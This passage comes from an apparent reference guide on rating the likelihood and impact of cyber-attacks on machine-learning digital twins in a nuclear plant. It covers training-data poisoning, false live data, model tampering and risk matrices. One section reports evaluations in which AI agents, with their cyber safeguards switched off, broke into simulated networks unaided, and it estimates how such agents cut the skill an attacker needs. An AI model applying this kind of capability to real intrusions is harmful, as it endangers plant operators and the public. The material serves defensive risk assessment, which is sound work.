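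Yockey's talk includes two figures from Microsoft from about 2020. One is an estimate that 89 percent of organizations lacked the right tools or skills to secure their machine-learning systems. The other is a forecast that 30 percent of cyber-attacks on AI would use training-data poisoning, model theft or deceptive inputs. The first figure concerns preparedness and the second is a share of an unknown total, so neither helps a plant judge whether to expect an attack once a year or once a century.

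Incidents at real plants are more informative, but only about part of the attack path. Spirito and Lamb mention spyware at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany and the Kudankulam plant in India. Neither infection directly compromised the core industrial control systems. These cases are good evidence that malicious software reaches nuclear operators' computers, but they don't show how often anyone alters a digital twin's training data.

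MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, keeps a public catalog called ATLAS of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies include both real incidents and exercises by researchers. One real case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users in 2016 and was soon posting abuse because some of them deliberately taught it to. Tay shows that people do poison deployed models when access is open and the motive is mischief, but a nuclear plant offers neither open access nor an audience. More generally, a catalog of cases can't provide an attack rate, because it leaves out systems that nobody attacked and attacks that nobody noticed. Poisoning can go unnoticed because a poisoned forecasting model may just seem inaccurate.

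When a team has no incident counts, it can at least grade the evidence for an attack on NIST's scale. An attack is "confirmed" if the organization has seen it, "expected" if its peers or partners have, and "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it. The two lower grades are "predicted", if a trusted source has forecast the attack, and "possible", if a somewhat credible source has described it. Spyware on a plant's office computers might be "anticipated" or "expected", depending on who the operator's partners are. Based on a laboratory study, tampering with a digital twin is "predicted" at most. Recording the grade beside the likelihood would keep readers from mistaking a laboratory demonstration for a record of incidents.

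### Attackers who respond to defenses

A deeper objection to rating the likelihood of an attack at all is that an attacker can look at the defenses and pick a way around them, which NIST calls "threat shifting". If a plant protects its live data, an attacker may turn to the training database, and the training-data attack becomes more likely even though the database itself hasn't changed. On this view, likelihood depends on everything else the attacker could do, and isn't a property of the attack itself.

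As an invented example, suppose an attacker inside the plant can make one attempt, cares only about succeeding, and knows the odds of success for each target: 80 percent for real-time data, 50 percent for training data and 20 percent for the model. The attacker chooses the real-time data. The plant then adds encryption that cuts those odds to 30 percent. A team that looks only at real-time data would credit the encryption with removing 50 percentage points of risk. But the attacker now chooses the training data and succeeds half the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls by only 30 points. The chance of a successful training-data attack also rises from zero to 50 percent.

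One reply is to rate only how feasible an attack is, leaving out whether an attacker would choose it. An attack on the database had a 50 percent chance of succeeding both before and after the encryption, so that rating stays valid. This approach works well for identifying weaknesses but less well for deciding what to fix first, because priorities depend on what attackers will do.

Another reply is that the ratings only have to hold for a stated set of defenses. When the defenses change, the team rates every attack again, including those the change didn't affect. I think this is the right practice for most plants, and it takes little work when there are only a few classes. However, a matrix made to justify buying a defense then can't also show the risk that remains after installing it.

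Not every attacker adapts. Attackers at the lower end of NIST's targeting scale look for any vulnerable organization of a certain type and are more likely to move on to another victim than to study one plant's database. A disgruntled employee may know only one way in. For attackers like these, likelihood is more like a failure rate. The objection is strongest for a patient attacker who wants to damage one particular plant, which is the kind of attacker in the nuclear study.

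In principle, game theory offers a more complete answer. An analyst lists the attacker's options and payoffs, works out the best attack against each possible set of defenses, and chooses the defenses that make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. The payoffs are hard to estimate because few plant operators know whether their most likely attacker would prefer a brief shutdown today or a subtle fault next year. A wrong guess can put the defenses in the wrong place.

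### AI agents and the skill rating

Expertise and elapsed time are rated by what a person would need to mount an attack. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can now supply much of that skill and speed.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 1, 2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated network to date. The institute had not planted a way in, so models had to find their own. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

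The test conditions affect how this result can be used in a rating. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test used a corporate network, so the result applies more directly to a plant's business systems than to its digital twins.

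The institute also has a simulated industrial control system, called Cooling Tower, which is closer to a power plant. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 tries. The lower success rate suggests that industrial systems were still harder for that model. The result doesn't show how the Astra models would do.

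An attacker gets less help from a model when its safeguards are on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' abilities are also limited. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges on real software and hardware in its tests, but none in the top "Elite" category.

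The nuclear training-data attack shows what such agents could do to a point total. The assumptions here are again this reference's own:

| Assumption | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without an agent | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 27, very low |
| Proficient person with an agent, one week | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 21, low |
| Layman with an agent, one day | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 17, medium |
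| Layman with an agent and easy access | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8, high |

An agent can remove at most 10 of the original 27 points by replacing skill and time. Guarded doors and confidential documents account for the other 17. The lack of an outside connection also protects the plant, because a model running in a company's data center can't work inside it unless the attacker brings in a connection. A model running on the attacker's own computer wouldn't need one. For a plant with remote access, the last row is the more worrying one.

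These ratings can go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length is measured by how long human experts take, and at that pace it would grow about sixfold in a year. Newer models have since exceeded the estimate. A skill score that a team set two years ago and never revisited is probably too high, and the feasibility rating that depends on it is probably too low.

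AI affects the nuclear study's ratings less, because Spirito and Lamb already assumed an expert attacker. Their low rating for model attacks is the most open to question, because it rests partly on the attacker needing detailed knowledge of the model, and an AI agent might work some of that out from the files. For the other classes, AI mainly increases the number of people who could attack with the expertise the study assumes, which its likelihood scale doesn't measure.

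## Rating impact

An impact rating assumes the attack succeeds and grades the resulting harm. Spirito and Lamb graded impact by how much each attack changed a model's accuracy. This is practical because researchers can measure accuracy on a test system without damaging a reactor. But plant owners worry about ruined equipment and lost electricity, which come several steps after a bad forecast, so ranking attacks by their effect on accuracy can give a different order than ranking them by harm.

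### From a wrong forecast to a loss

In the training-data attack on the AutoML forecaster, Spirito and Lamb altered the stored feedwater readings for one steam generator and retrained the model. While the reactor was changing power, the retrained model overpredicted the steam generator's total flow by 210 kilograms per second. A control system that relied on this forecast would cut the water supply to correct an excess that did not exist. In the September talk, Yockey describes the feedwater valve closing fully. The steam generator would then lose water and might boil dry unless the reactor shut down first.

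| Link in the chain | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The forecast is 210 kg/s too high | Measurement |
| Control action | The feedwater valve closes | Inference from the forecast |
| Physical effect | The steam generator loses water, or the reactor shuts down | Inference |
| Loss | The plant sells no electricity while staff investigate | No estimate in dollars or days |

A team can rate impact at any of these links, as long as it uses the same one for every attack. Model error is the easiest to measure and works well for comparing two versions of one model. A budget depends on loss, but estimating loss requires assumptions about the controller, the safety systems and the length of the outage. The physical effect is often a good compromise, since engineers can estimate it with a plant simulator.

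The same attack had the opposite effect on the hand-tuned forecaster, making it predict too little flow. The control system might respond by adding water until the steam generator "goes solid", meaning that liquid fills the space meant for steam. One attack could therefore dry out a steam generator or flood it, depending on which version of the twin the plant runs. Accuracy scores usually don't include the direction of an error, so they can't show which of the two would happen.

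### Two ways to average errors

Spirito and Lamb scored the forecasters by mean absolute error (MAE) and the fault detectors by mean squared error (MSE). Both compare a model's output with the true value at many points and average the gaps:

*MAE = average of |forecast − actual value|*

*MSE = average of (reconstructed value − actual value)²*

Suppose a model misses four flow readings by 2 kg/s each. Its MAE is 2 and its MSE is 4. A second model misses three readings by 1 kg/s and the fourth by 5. Its MAE is also 2, but its MSE is (1 + 1 + 1 + 25) ÷ 4 = 7. MSE suits a fault detector because squaring gives extra weight to large misses, which faults tend to produce.

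The table below gives the measured results. The forecaster rows show the training-data attack, and the last row shows the real-time-data attack.

| Twin and test | Metric | Before | After | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML forecaster, training data | MAE | 0.0116 | 0.0974 | 8.4 | 0.0858 |
| AutoML forecaster, live data, steady power | MAE | 0.0166 | 3.2476 | 196 | 3.2310 |
| AutoML forecaster, live data, changing power | MAE | 0.0138 | 7.1770 | 520 | 7.1632 |
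| Hand-tuned forecaster, training data | MAE | 0.0600 | about 0.141 | 2.4 | 0.081 |
| Hand-tuned forecaster, live data, steady power | MAE | 0.2023 | under 3.2476 | under 16.1 | under 3.05 |
| Hand-tuned forecaster, live data, changing power | MAE | 0.1992 | 5.0167 | 25 | 4.8175 |
| Fault detector, live data | MSE | 0.00004071 | 0.08385 | 2,060 | 0.0838 |

The 0.141 follows from the gap Spirito and Lamb report between the two forecasters after the attack. For steady power, they say only that the hand-tuned forecaster's error was lower than the AutoML forecaster's.

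All of these scores are hard to convert into an amount of water. The forecasters' seven variables mix flows in kilograms per second with levels in percent, and Spirito and Lamb state no unit for the MAE, so a reader cannot picture an MAE of 7.177 the way they can picture 210 kg/s of missing water.

### Ratio or difference

When the reactor was changing power, the attack multiplied the AutoML forecaster's error by 520 and the hand-tuned forecaster's by 25. By that measure, it did about 21 times as much harm to the AutoML forecaster. Measured by the absolute increase in error, which was 7.16 for the AutoML forecaster and 4.82 for the hand-tuned one, it did about 1.5 times as much.

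The ratios differ mostly because the AutoML forecaster was much more accurate before the attack. At that point, the hand-tuned forecaster's error was 14.4 times as large as the AutoML forecaster's. After the attack, the AutoML forecaster's error was 1.43 times as large as the hand-tuned one's. Multiplying the two figures gives the factor of 21. Rating impact by ratio therefore largely penalizes the AutoML forecaster for its earlier accuracy.

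The choice between ratios and final errors affects what people conclude about the two development methods. The ratios fit Spirito and Lamb's statement that the AutoML forecaster is "notably more susceptible" to the training-data attack. The final errors fit the abstract of the journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, which says that the two frameworks showed similar resilience and that neither is inherently more secure.

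The final error is better than the ratio for rating harm, because the controller acts on the forecast it receives, however accurate earlier forecasts were. Ratios are more useful for detection, because a monitor that compares live forecasts with later readings should catch a 520-fold rise over the model's normal error.

A team also has to choose which data to test on. The AutoML forecaster still beat the hand-tuned one on the altered training data, with an error of 0.0974 against about 0.141, but it did worse than the hand-tuned one on live data. An engineer who checked only the training score would see a somewhat mediocre model and might well install it.

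Comparing ratios across different metrics is even less informative. The fault detector's 2,060-fold increase looks four times as bad as the forecaster's 520-fold increase, but the fault detector's figure is a ratio of squared errors. Taking the square root gives a 45-fold increase in the typical size of an error. Even then, no formula converts one figure into the other, because they measure errors in different tasks: reconstructing the present state of a whole plant and forecasting one steam generator.

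### When a larger error means a louder alarm

The fault detector's score is further complicated because a large error doesn't necessarily mean poor performance, as it does for a forecaster. The detector is supposed to have a large error when something is wrong, because that error triggers its alarm.

In the real-time-data attack, the researchers falsified the reported position of a feedwater valve. The false reading copied a valve fault they had already put into the detector's data as an example of a malfunction. Yockey reports the squared error rose by more than 20 percent for 50 of the 70 plant variables, probably because the detector reconstructs all of them from the same compressed summary.

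Yockey doesn't say which version of the detector produced these figures. They probably come from the hand-tuned version, because the starting error of 0.00004071 is close to that version's training error of 0.00002208. If so, the attack pushed the error to about 150 times the alarm threshold of 0.0005611, and the detector responded to the false data as its designers intended.

The harm here is a false alarm, which could lead the control system to shut down a healthy reactor. An evasion attack that hid a real fault would leave the detector's error low. A team that rated impact by the change in squared error would therefore rank the false alarm far above the hidden fault, although the hidden fault could do more physical damage.

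For a fault detector, it makes more sense to count missed faults and false alarms separately, because each leads to a different physical effect, which the team can then rate.

### Model attacks

There is much less evidence on the impact of model attacks. Spirito and Lamb call them "considerably less impactful" than the other two classes but give no error figures from before and after an attack. The only measurement is in the May slides, where Yockey reports changing a model's hyperparameters and weights so that 50 percent of the training data looked anomalous, compared with the normal 1.7 percent.

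This is a third kind of metric, a share of readings, so it can't go on a common scale with the MAE or the MSE. The effect also doesn't seem small, because a detector that raises an alarm on half of its data is useless, and an automatic control system that acted on those alarms would constantly shut down.

Yockey expects less harm because the other twins keep working and can make up for the damaged one, whereas the effects of false data can spread across models. The real-time-data attack supports this, since Spirito and Lamb say it manipulated both the fault detector and the forecaster. The training-data attack supports it less well, because they found that nearly all the damage was in one model, the forecaster, with minimal effects on the fault detector and the state classifier.

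The harm also depends on how visible a change is. *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks* (Spirito, Zhang and Hossain, 2023) distinguishes crude changes to hyperparameters from carefully chosen ones. Crude changes can badly disrupt a model, but defenders can easily notice the drop in performance and restore the old settings. Careful changes reduce performance only slightly and may go unnoticed. The crude attack would score higher on the nuclear study's impact scale, although the careful one could last for months.

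In *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks*, Spirito, Kerby and colleagues (2023) advise developers to keep retraining their models because retraining can remove a backdoor from a tampered model. An impact rating for a model attack should therefore include how long the team expects the altered model to stay in use.

### Large errors with limited harm

Several systems that don't depend on the forecast protect the reactor if the forecast is wrong. Relief valves release pressure if it rises too far, and injection systems add water if the reactor loses cooling water. Spirito and Lamb note that if one steam generator fails, the second could compensate and allow the plant to keep operating safely. An automatic shutdown, or scram, stops the chain reaction if conditions leave the permitted range.

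Spirito and Lamb conclude that an attacker would also have to attack the safety systems to cause "departure from nucleate boiling". In this condition, a film of steam covers the hot fuel rods and keeps water from cooling them, so the fuel can overheat. They consider a shutdown followed by an investigation both the most plausible and the best outcome of the training-data attack. So the 520-fold increase in model error may cause no injury or release of radiation.

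They also credit the AutoML models with an "inherent safety mechanism" because safety systems would shut down the reactor before serious damage occurred. But those systems belong to the plant and would protect it just as well if the forecasts came from a hand-tuned model. A team that lowers the AutoML version's impact rating for this reason has to lower the hand-tuned version's too.

Safety systems protect against a false reading only if they don't rely on it. A shutdown system with its own water-level sensor still works when an attacker falsifies the control system's copy of the data, but one that uses the falsified data may not. A careful team rates the physical effect twice, once with the safety systems working and once with the relevant ones disabled. The second rating is for a different attack, which needs more steps and so has its own likelihood.

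A safe shutdown can still be expensive. Suppose a plant produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. It loses 1,000 × 24 × $50 = $1.2 million in sales each day it is shut down. Under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, a five-day shutdown costing $6 million falls in the second-highest severity category. A nine-day shutdown costing $10.8 million falls in the highest, the same category as a death.

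### Small errors that no alarm catches

An error too small to trigger an alarm can still do harm if it lasts. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a steam generator can lose 21,000 kilograms of water before the reactor shuts down. If the control system supplies too little water and nothing corrects it:

*time until shutdown = water that can be lost ÷ shortfall per second*

A shortfall of 210 kg/s uses up the margin in 100 seconds. A model error 30 times smaller, causing a shortfall of 7 kg/s, has the same physical effect in 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. The slower loss gives operators more time to step in but less reason to look. A controller that checks the actual water level would correct either shortfall, so the calculation applies only where that check is missing or its readings are also false.

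The detector's threshold can let such errors through. If Yockey's starting figure does describe the hand-tuned detector, its error could rise almost 14-fold without setting off an alarm. Averaging over hundreds of sensors can also hide an attack on a dozen of them, according to Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*.

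Blakely and colleagues worked with data from a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory that circulates molten sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors. The loop has no nuclear core. In one of their scenarios, an attacker slowly rescales the flow readings over hours or days. Every reading stays within its normal range, so a simple threshold alarm does not trigger until conditions become severe. The researchers list inadequate cooling, thermal stress and pump damage as possible results.

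In another example, a heater keeps sodium in a pipe from freezing. The researchers added 5°C to a temperature reading, which raised it above the heater's 250°C set point. In a live plant, this error of about 2 percent could be enough to switch the heater off. A much larger error that left the reading on the same side of the set point might change nothing. The effect on the control action depends on whether an error crosses a point at which the controller behaves differently.

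Some harm builds up gradually without ever creating the dangerous conditions that trigger relief valves and shutdown systems. Blakely and colleagues list premature equipment failure as a possible result of false flow oscillations, and accelerated corrosion as a possible result of false temperature readings. The safeguards that make a large forecast error tolerable offer little protection against this gradual wear.

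### Severity tiers grade the attack

Newer work on reactors grades attacks more finely than low, medium and high. Blakely and colleagues ran each of 12 attack scenarios at five severity tiers: 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 percent of a maximum. An attack that rescales a reading changes it by 1 percent at the lowest tier and halves or doubles it at the highest. Attacks that delay data range from milliseconds to seconds.

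These tiers measure how much an attacker changes the data, which happens before the first link in the chain. The researchers altered copies of recorded data, not the running control loop, so they observed no physical response. Their lists of possible damage are engineering judgments. "Severe" reasonably describes the top tier of attack, but a team can't use that label as an impact rating.

The tiers were also poor predictors of whether an attack would be detected. The researchers tested four kinds of detector and scored each by the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 means perfect separation of attack data from normal data and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.656. Across the scenarios, the correlation between tier and AUC ranged only from −0.28 to 0.25, and in some scenarios larger attacks were slightly harder to detect. In one of the hardest scenarios to detect, the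 attack rounded readings and added noise. The rounding made the data look steadier than real measurements, and one detector rated the genuine data as more suspicious.

Blakely and colleagues suspect that the tiers were too close together. A detector often behaves like a switch, so doubling an attack that is already obvious, or still far too small to notice, makes little difference. They suggest that useful tiers may need to differ by factors of 10 to 100.

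An impact percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing the maximum it is measured against. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the work, sets the top tier for flow readings at a 30 percent change, while the longer report gives a halving or doubling as the general maximum for rescaling. A rating of 100 percent can therefore refer to quite different attacks.

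### Four kinds of harm

The car industry starts from the other end of the chain. ISO/SAE 21434 grades harm to road users under four headings and rates each one separately. Its example criteria run roughly as follows:

| Harm | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Death, or injuries a person may not survive | Serious injuries that a person will probably survive | Light or moderate injuries | No injuries |
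| **Financial** | A loss the person may never overcome | A substantial loss the person can overcome | An inconvenient loss | Little or no loss |
| **Operational** | Loss of a core vehicle function | Loss of an important function | Partial loss of performance | No noticeable effect |
| **Privacy** | Highly sensitive data, easy to link to a person | Highly sensitive but hard to link, or sensitive and easy to link | Sensitive but hard to link, or not sensitive but easy to link | Not sensitive and hard to link |

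Separate ratings distinguish a long outage from a death, which can share a category on the military scale. They also cover privacy attacks. But each attack now has four impact ratings, and a two-axis grid has room for only one. Many teams use the highest, which is cautious but gives the same rating to an attack that is severe under one heading and an attack that is severe under all four. The separate ratings should therefore be kept.

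The criteria can't be used unchanged for a power plant, because the automotive scale covers harm to road users and leaves out the manufacturer's losses. Analysts rating impact at a plant have to consider its workers, neighbors and owner, and should specify whose harm each heading covers.

### Setting the boundaries first

A team should write down where each level begins before it measures anything. Otherwise, someone who already knows the results can choose the ranking by choosing the boundary, perhaps without meaning to. For example, if "high" means more than a 100-fold increase in error, the AutoML forecaster rates high and the hand-tuned one doesn't. If "high" means a final MAE above 4, both rate high, but if the boundary is an MAE of 8, neither does.

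The scale below is an invented example for a power plant. It rates physical effects and losses and leaves model error out.

| Level | Safety of workers and public | Lost generation | Owner's financial loss | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | No safety system has to act | None | Under $1 million | Nothing useful to an attacker |
| **Medium** | A safety system acts and works | Up to 7 days | $1 million to $10 million | Some design details |
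| **High** | Injury, radioactive release or failure of a safety system | More than 7 days | Over $10 million | Details that make another attack much easier |

Suppose the training-data attack leads to an automatic shutdown and a two-day investigation. At $1.2 million a day, the plant loses $2.4 million in sales. The attack rates medium for safety, generation and money, and low for confidential information. If the false alarm from the real-time-data attack also shuts the plant for two days, that attack gets the same ratings. There is then no need to compare the forecaster's error of 7.177 with the detector's error of 0.08385, because both attacks end in a shutdown.

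The two attacks may cause outages of different lengths, which the team can debate using evidence. Recovering from a training-data attack includes retraining the AutoML forecaster, which takes 20 hours. A real-time-data attack requires no retraining, but staff have to find out how the false readings got in.

Once the physical levels are fixed, engineers can work backward to a limit for model error. Suppose operators need ten minutes to notice a falling water level and respond. The invented margin of 21,000 kilograms would last that long at a shortfall of 35 kg/s (21,000 kg divided by 600 seconds). Any forecast error that causes a larger shortfall leaves operators too little time, so 35 kg/s is a sensible limit for that model in that plant. The 210 kg/s error is six times that limit.

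The written scale also needs to state the operating conditions for the test, the safety systems the team assumes are working, and the period over which it counts losses. After the attack, the AutoML forecaster's error was 3.3 when power was steady and 7.1 when it was changing, so a boundary between those values would give the same attack two ratings. A team can specify the worse condition in advance or rate both.

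Sometimes the results show that a boundary was badly placed, for example when every attack falls in the same level. Moving the boundary is legitimate if the team keeps the original, records the reason and rates every attack again on the new scale.

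## Where training-data, real-time-data and model attacks are placed

The nuclear team published two sets of risk matrices in 2023, with different attacks ranked as the worst. In the May matrices, tampering with training data was the top risk for the AutoML version of the control system, while real-time-data attacks had a low impact on it. In the September matrices, real-time-data attacks ranked first for both versions. Both sets used a simulated plant of the same type and the same three classes of attack, so the change shows how much a placement depends on how a team runs its tests and groups its threats.

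### The May matrices

In the May slides, Yockey placed six attack paths in a matrix for each version. One path falsifies live readings. Two lead to the training database, one by guessing a password and the other by bypassing the login. The other three lead to the stored model through malware that changes its weights, malware that changes its hyperparameters, and an existing database function that gives access to both.

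For the hand-tuned version, the matrix looked like this:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | None | Training data, guessed password | Real-time data |
| **Medium** | None | Weights, malicious software | None |
| **Low** | Hyperparameters, malicious software | Training data, login avoided | Weights or hyperparameters, database function |

For the AutoML version, it looked like this:

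| Likelihood | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Real-time data | None | Training data, guessed password |
| **Medium** | None | Weights, malicious software | None |
| **Low** | Weights or hyperparameters, database function | Hyperparameters, malicious software | Training data, login avoided |

Yockey used the same criteria for likelihood and impact as the September report. Each path has the same row in both tables, and only its column can differ.

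The training-data placements are consistent, since both routes into the database share a column in each table. The model-attack placements are harder to follow. On the AutoML version, changing either the weights or the hyperparameters is rated as medium impact, but the route that gives access to both is rated as low. An attacker who can change both can do everything that an attacker with access to only one can do, so the impact shouldn't be lower unless that route limits the changes. Six of the twelve placements concern models, and most of those six are probably estimates because they are supported by only one measurement of a model attack.

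Yockey concluded that the two versions were "inherently tied" for cyber risk, and the matrices come close to showing that. Five of the six occupied cells are the same in both. The sixth is high likelihood in both, but medium impact for the hand-tuned version and low impact for AutoML, which leaves AutoML slightly better off. But a plant has to defend against particular attacks, so the better version depends on where it is exposed. On these ratings, an operator with a well-protected database and an exposed controller network would be better off with the AutoML version, while the hand-tuned version would suit an operator whose database is the more exposed of the two.

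### The September matrices

By September, the team had merged the six paths into three classes. Spirito and Lamb describe the new placements and the reasons for them:

| Attack class | Likelihood | Hand-tuned version | AutoML version | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time data** | High | Red | Red | Tools are easy to get; false readings affected the fault detector and the forecaster and could cause a needless shutdown |
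| **Training data** | Medium | Red, high impact | Not among the main red risks | Plants often keep old data in common database products with publicly known weaknesses |
| **Model** | Low | Less impact than the data attacks | Medium impact | The attacker needs specific knowledge; retraining tends to overwrite the changes; the other twins limit the harm |

The last reason in the table comes from Yockey's talk that month. A third matrix, which combines the two versions, ranks real-time-data attacks first, training-data attacks second and model attacks last.

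Spirito and Lamb kept the likelihoods the same for the hand-tuned and AutoML versions, and medium likelihood with high impact is red on the hand-tuned matrix. If training-data attacks aren't red for the AutoML version, their impact there must be medium or low.

This is less certain because Spirito and Lamb discuss the hand-tuned version's two red attacks under a figure number whose caption says AutoML. If the caption were right, training-data attacks would be red for AutoML only, as one might expect from the May ratings. But the figure number is probably the mistake, because Spirito and Lamb explicitly name the hand-tuned version and then explain why AutoML fared better. The abstract of the journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, gives only an overall verdict, so it doesn't settle the question.

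### Why the order changed

Three of the four placements for data attacks changed in four months. The table uses the easier of the two training-data paths for May.

| Attack and version | May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time data, hand-tuned | High likelihood, high impact | High likelihood, red |
| Real-time data, AutoML | High likelihood, low impact | High likelihood, red |
| Training data, hand-tuned | High likelihood, medium impact | Medium likelihood, high impact |
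| Training data, AutoML | High likelihood, high impact | Medium likelihood, medium or low impact |

Spirito and Lamb don't discuss the May ratings, so any explanation has to come from differences in the tests and the grouping.

The rating for real-time-data attacks on AutoML may have risen from "low" in May to "red" in September because the two ratings considered different digital twins. The May example showed how false live data affected the hand-tuned forecaster, while in September Yockey reported its effect on the fault detector. A forecaster that draws on seven variables might barely react to one false valve position, but a fault detector is supposed to react. Spirito and Lamb found that both versions of the detector could recognize a genuine fault in that valve, so a false reading that imitated the fault should trigger both. If the different twins do explain the change, "low" could be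 right for the AutoML forecaster and "red" for the AutoML detector. However, Yockey's September error figure appears to be for the hand-tuned detector, which would leave the AutoML detector's new rating without a measurement of its own.

Grouping the two paths into the database may explain why training-data attacks were later rated less likely. The later rating, "medium", is halfway between the two paths' ratings in May, although Yockey doesn't describe averaging them and the September talk gives other reasons for caution.

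The hand-tuned version's impact may have risen because of the operating conditions. Yockey says the live data in the May tests came from a reactor at full power. The September report adds tests with changing power, where the hand-tuned forecaster had its largest error. The models may also have differed. In May, the team trained on 70 percent of its stored data and kept 30 percent for checking. According to the September report, it used 95 percent to train the fault detector and about 80 percent to train the other twins. Nobody has published a test of how much this matters, though it seems unlikely to move an attack by two levels.

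That leaves the AutoML version's lower impact from training-data attacks, which depends on an argument about safety systems.

In every matrix, the worst cell holds an attack on data, and real-time-data attacks are in the red zone for the hand-tuned version in both sets of ratings. A manager of this plant could reasonably protect the data before the model files. The order of the two data attacks is much less certain, because it changed between the two sets even though no new kind of attacker or attack had appeared. The same small team also produced both sets, and a different team's ratings might well differ more.

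### Testing the September order

After the training-data attack, the AutoML forecaster had a larger error on live data than the hand-tuned one, so the attack should rate at least as high on the AutoML version by the study's own measure of impact. Spirito and Lamb still put the attack in the red zone only for the hand-tuned version, because safety systems would shut down the AutoML-controlled reactor before serious damage occurred.

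The two ratings use different criteria, with the hand-tuned version rated on model error and the AutoML version rated lower based on what would happen to the plant, although the same safety systems protect both. The two forecasters erred in opposite directions, so the difference might still be justified if a steam generator that is losing water triggers a shutdown sooner than one that is overfilling. Spirito and Lamb don't give shutdown times for either case, and they say the hand-tuned version's error could also trigger a shutdown.

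The ratings can be redone one criterion at a time. The table keeps the September likelihoods and uses the bicycle grid's colors. For consequences to the plant, it rates a successful automatic shutdown as medium impact.

| Attack | Likelihood | Rated by model error | Rated by plant consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time data, either version | High | High impact, red | Medium impact, red |
| Training data, hand-tuned | Medium | High impact, red | Medium impact, yellow |
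| Training data, AutoML | Medium | High impact, red | Medium impact, yellow |

Under either criterion, the versions no longer differ. The two attack classes keep their order, with real-time-data attacks first because they are more likely and have at least as much impact. Their first place therefore depends entirely on the likelihood ratings, which are open to challenge.

Yockey cites the need for retraining as a reason to consider training-data attacks less likely. In the study's scenario, however, the attacker may pose as someone retraining the models, so the false data would probably reach a model soon. Breaking in during an outage also makes real-time-data attacks harder. A team that considered both points might rate the likelihood of training-data attacks as high and that of real-time-data attacks as medium. Combined with the impacts in the last column, these ratings would make training-data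 attacks red and real-time-data attacks yellow.

There is also a case for giving training-data attacks the higher impact. Spirito and Lamb point out that the false training data had little effect on the fault detector, so the control system could act on a bad forecast without registering any malfunction. The false alarm from the real-time-data attack costs money, but it does prompt the operators to investigate.

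The case for ranking model attacks last is weaker than it appears. Spirito and Lamb say that these attacks matter less because models are "not heavily relied upon during real-time testing". This can't be true of the model's weights, which a running model uses for every forecast. It may be true of the saved file, since a program that has already loaded a model may not read the file again until it restarts, but that only delays the attack. The other reasons, that model attacks take detailed knowledge and that retraining overwrites them, hold for some plants and some attackers. With so few measurements, the ranking mostly reflects the team's expectation that model attacks would do less harm.

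### Has anyone proved that neither version is more secure?

The evidence in *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* amounts to "proving that neither is inherently more secure" only under some meanings of "inherently".

The May ratings show that neither method is better against every attack, since one example in each direction is enough and the AutoML version did better against false live data and worse against tampered training data. The ratings are far from enough to show that the two methods carry equal risk, as Yockey's May abstract claims, because a small test can find no clear winner even when there is one.

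The test was small. The team built one hand-tuned and one AutoML model for each twin, and each data attack altered one variable. Spirito and Lamb report no repeated training runs. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so training the same design twice gives two slightly different models, and an attack may affect one more than the other. Without repeated runs, the results can't show how much of the gap between the hand-tuned and AutoML models is due to chance.

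It is also unclear what the AutoML results represent. The team used an existing AutoML package for the fault detector and the state classifier. For the forecaster, it found that most packages could predict only one variable or needed more data than a single steam generator provides, so it wrote a simple search program. The program tuned three types of neural network, including the type used in the hand-tuned forecaster, and kept the most accurate. On slightly different data, it might have kept the same type as the hand-tuned forecaster, and the two forecasters might have behaved much alike. An engineer could also have chosen the winning design by hand. The results are therefore better evidence about two particular networks than about two ways of developing them.

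A stronger test would train each version many times, attack several variables at several strengths, and compare the spread of results. In May, Yockey listed part of this as future work, including tests of other AutoML packages and more attack scenarios. Yockey's thesis also attacked the same three targets on a second reactor simulator, and a ranking that held on both would be more credible than one from either alone. Until someone runs the larger test, a plant has little reason to choose a development method on security grounds.

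### Attacks on a car's camera

A second set of placements comes from research on self-driving cars. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on the security of car cameras. They used the automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 to give each of 38 published attacks a risk value from 1 to 5.

All 38 attacks interfere with a running system, so they belong to the nuclear study's real-time-data class. Kühr and colleagues sorted them by the stage at which they take effect. Light from the street passes through the lens to the sensor, processing adjusts the resulting image's color and size, and software then uses the image to recognize objects or plan a route.

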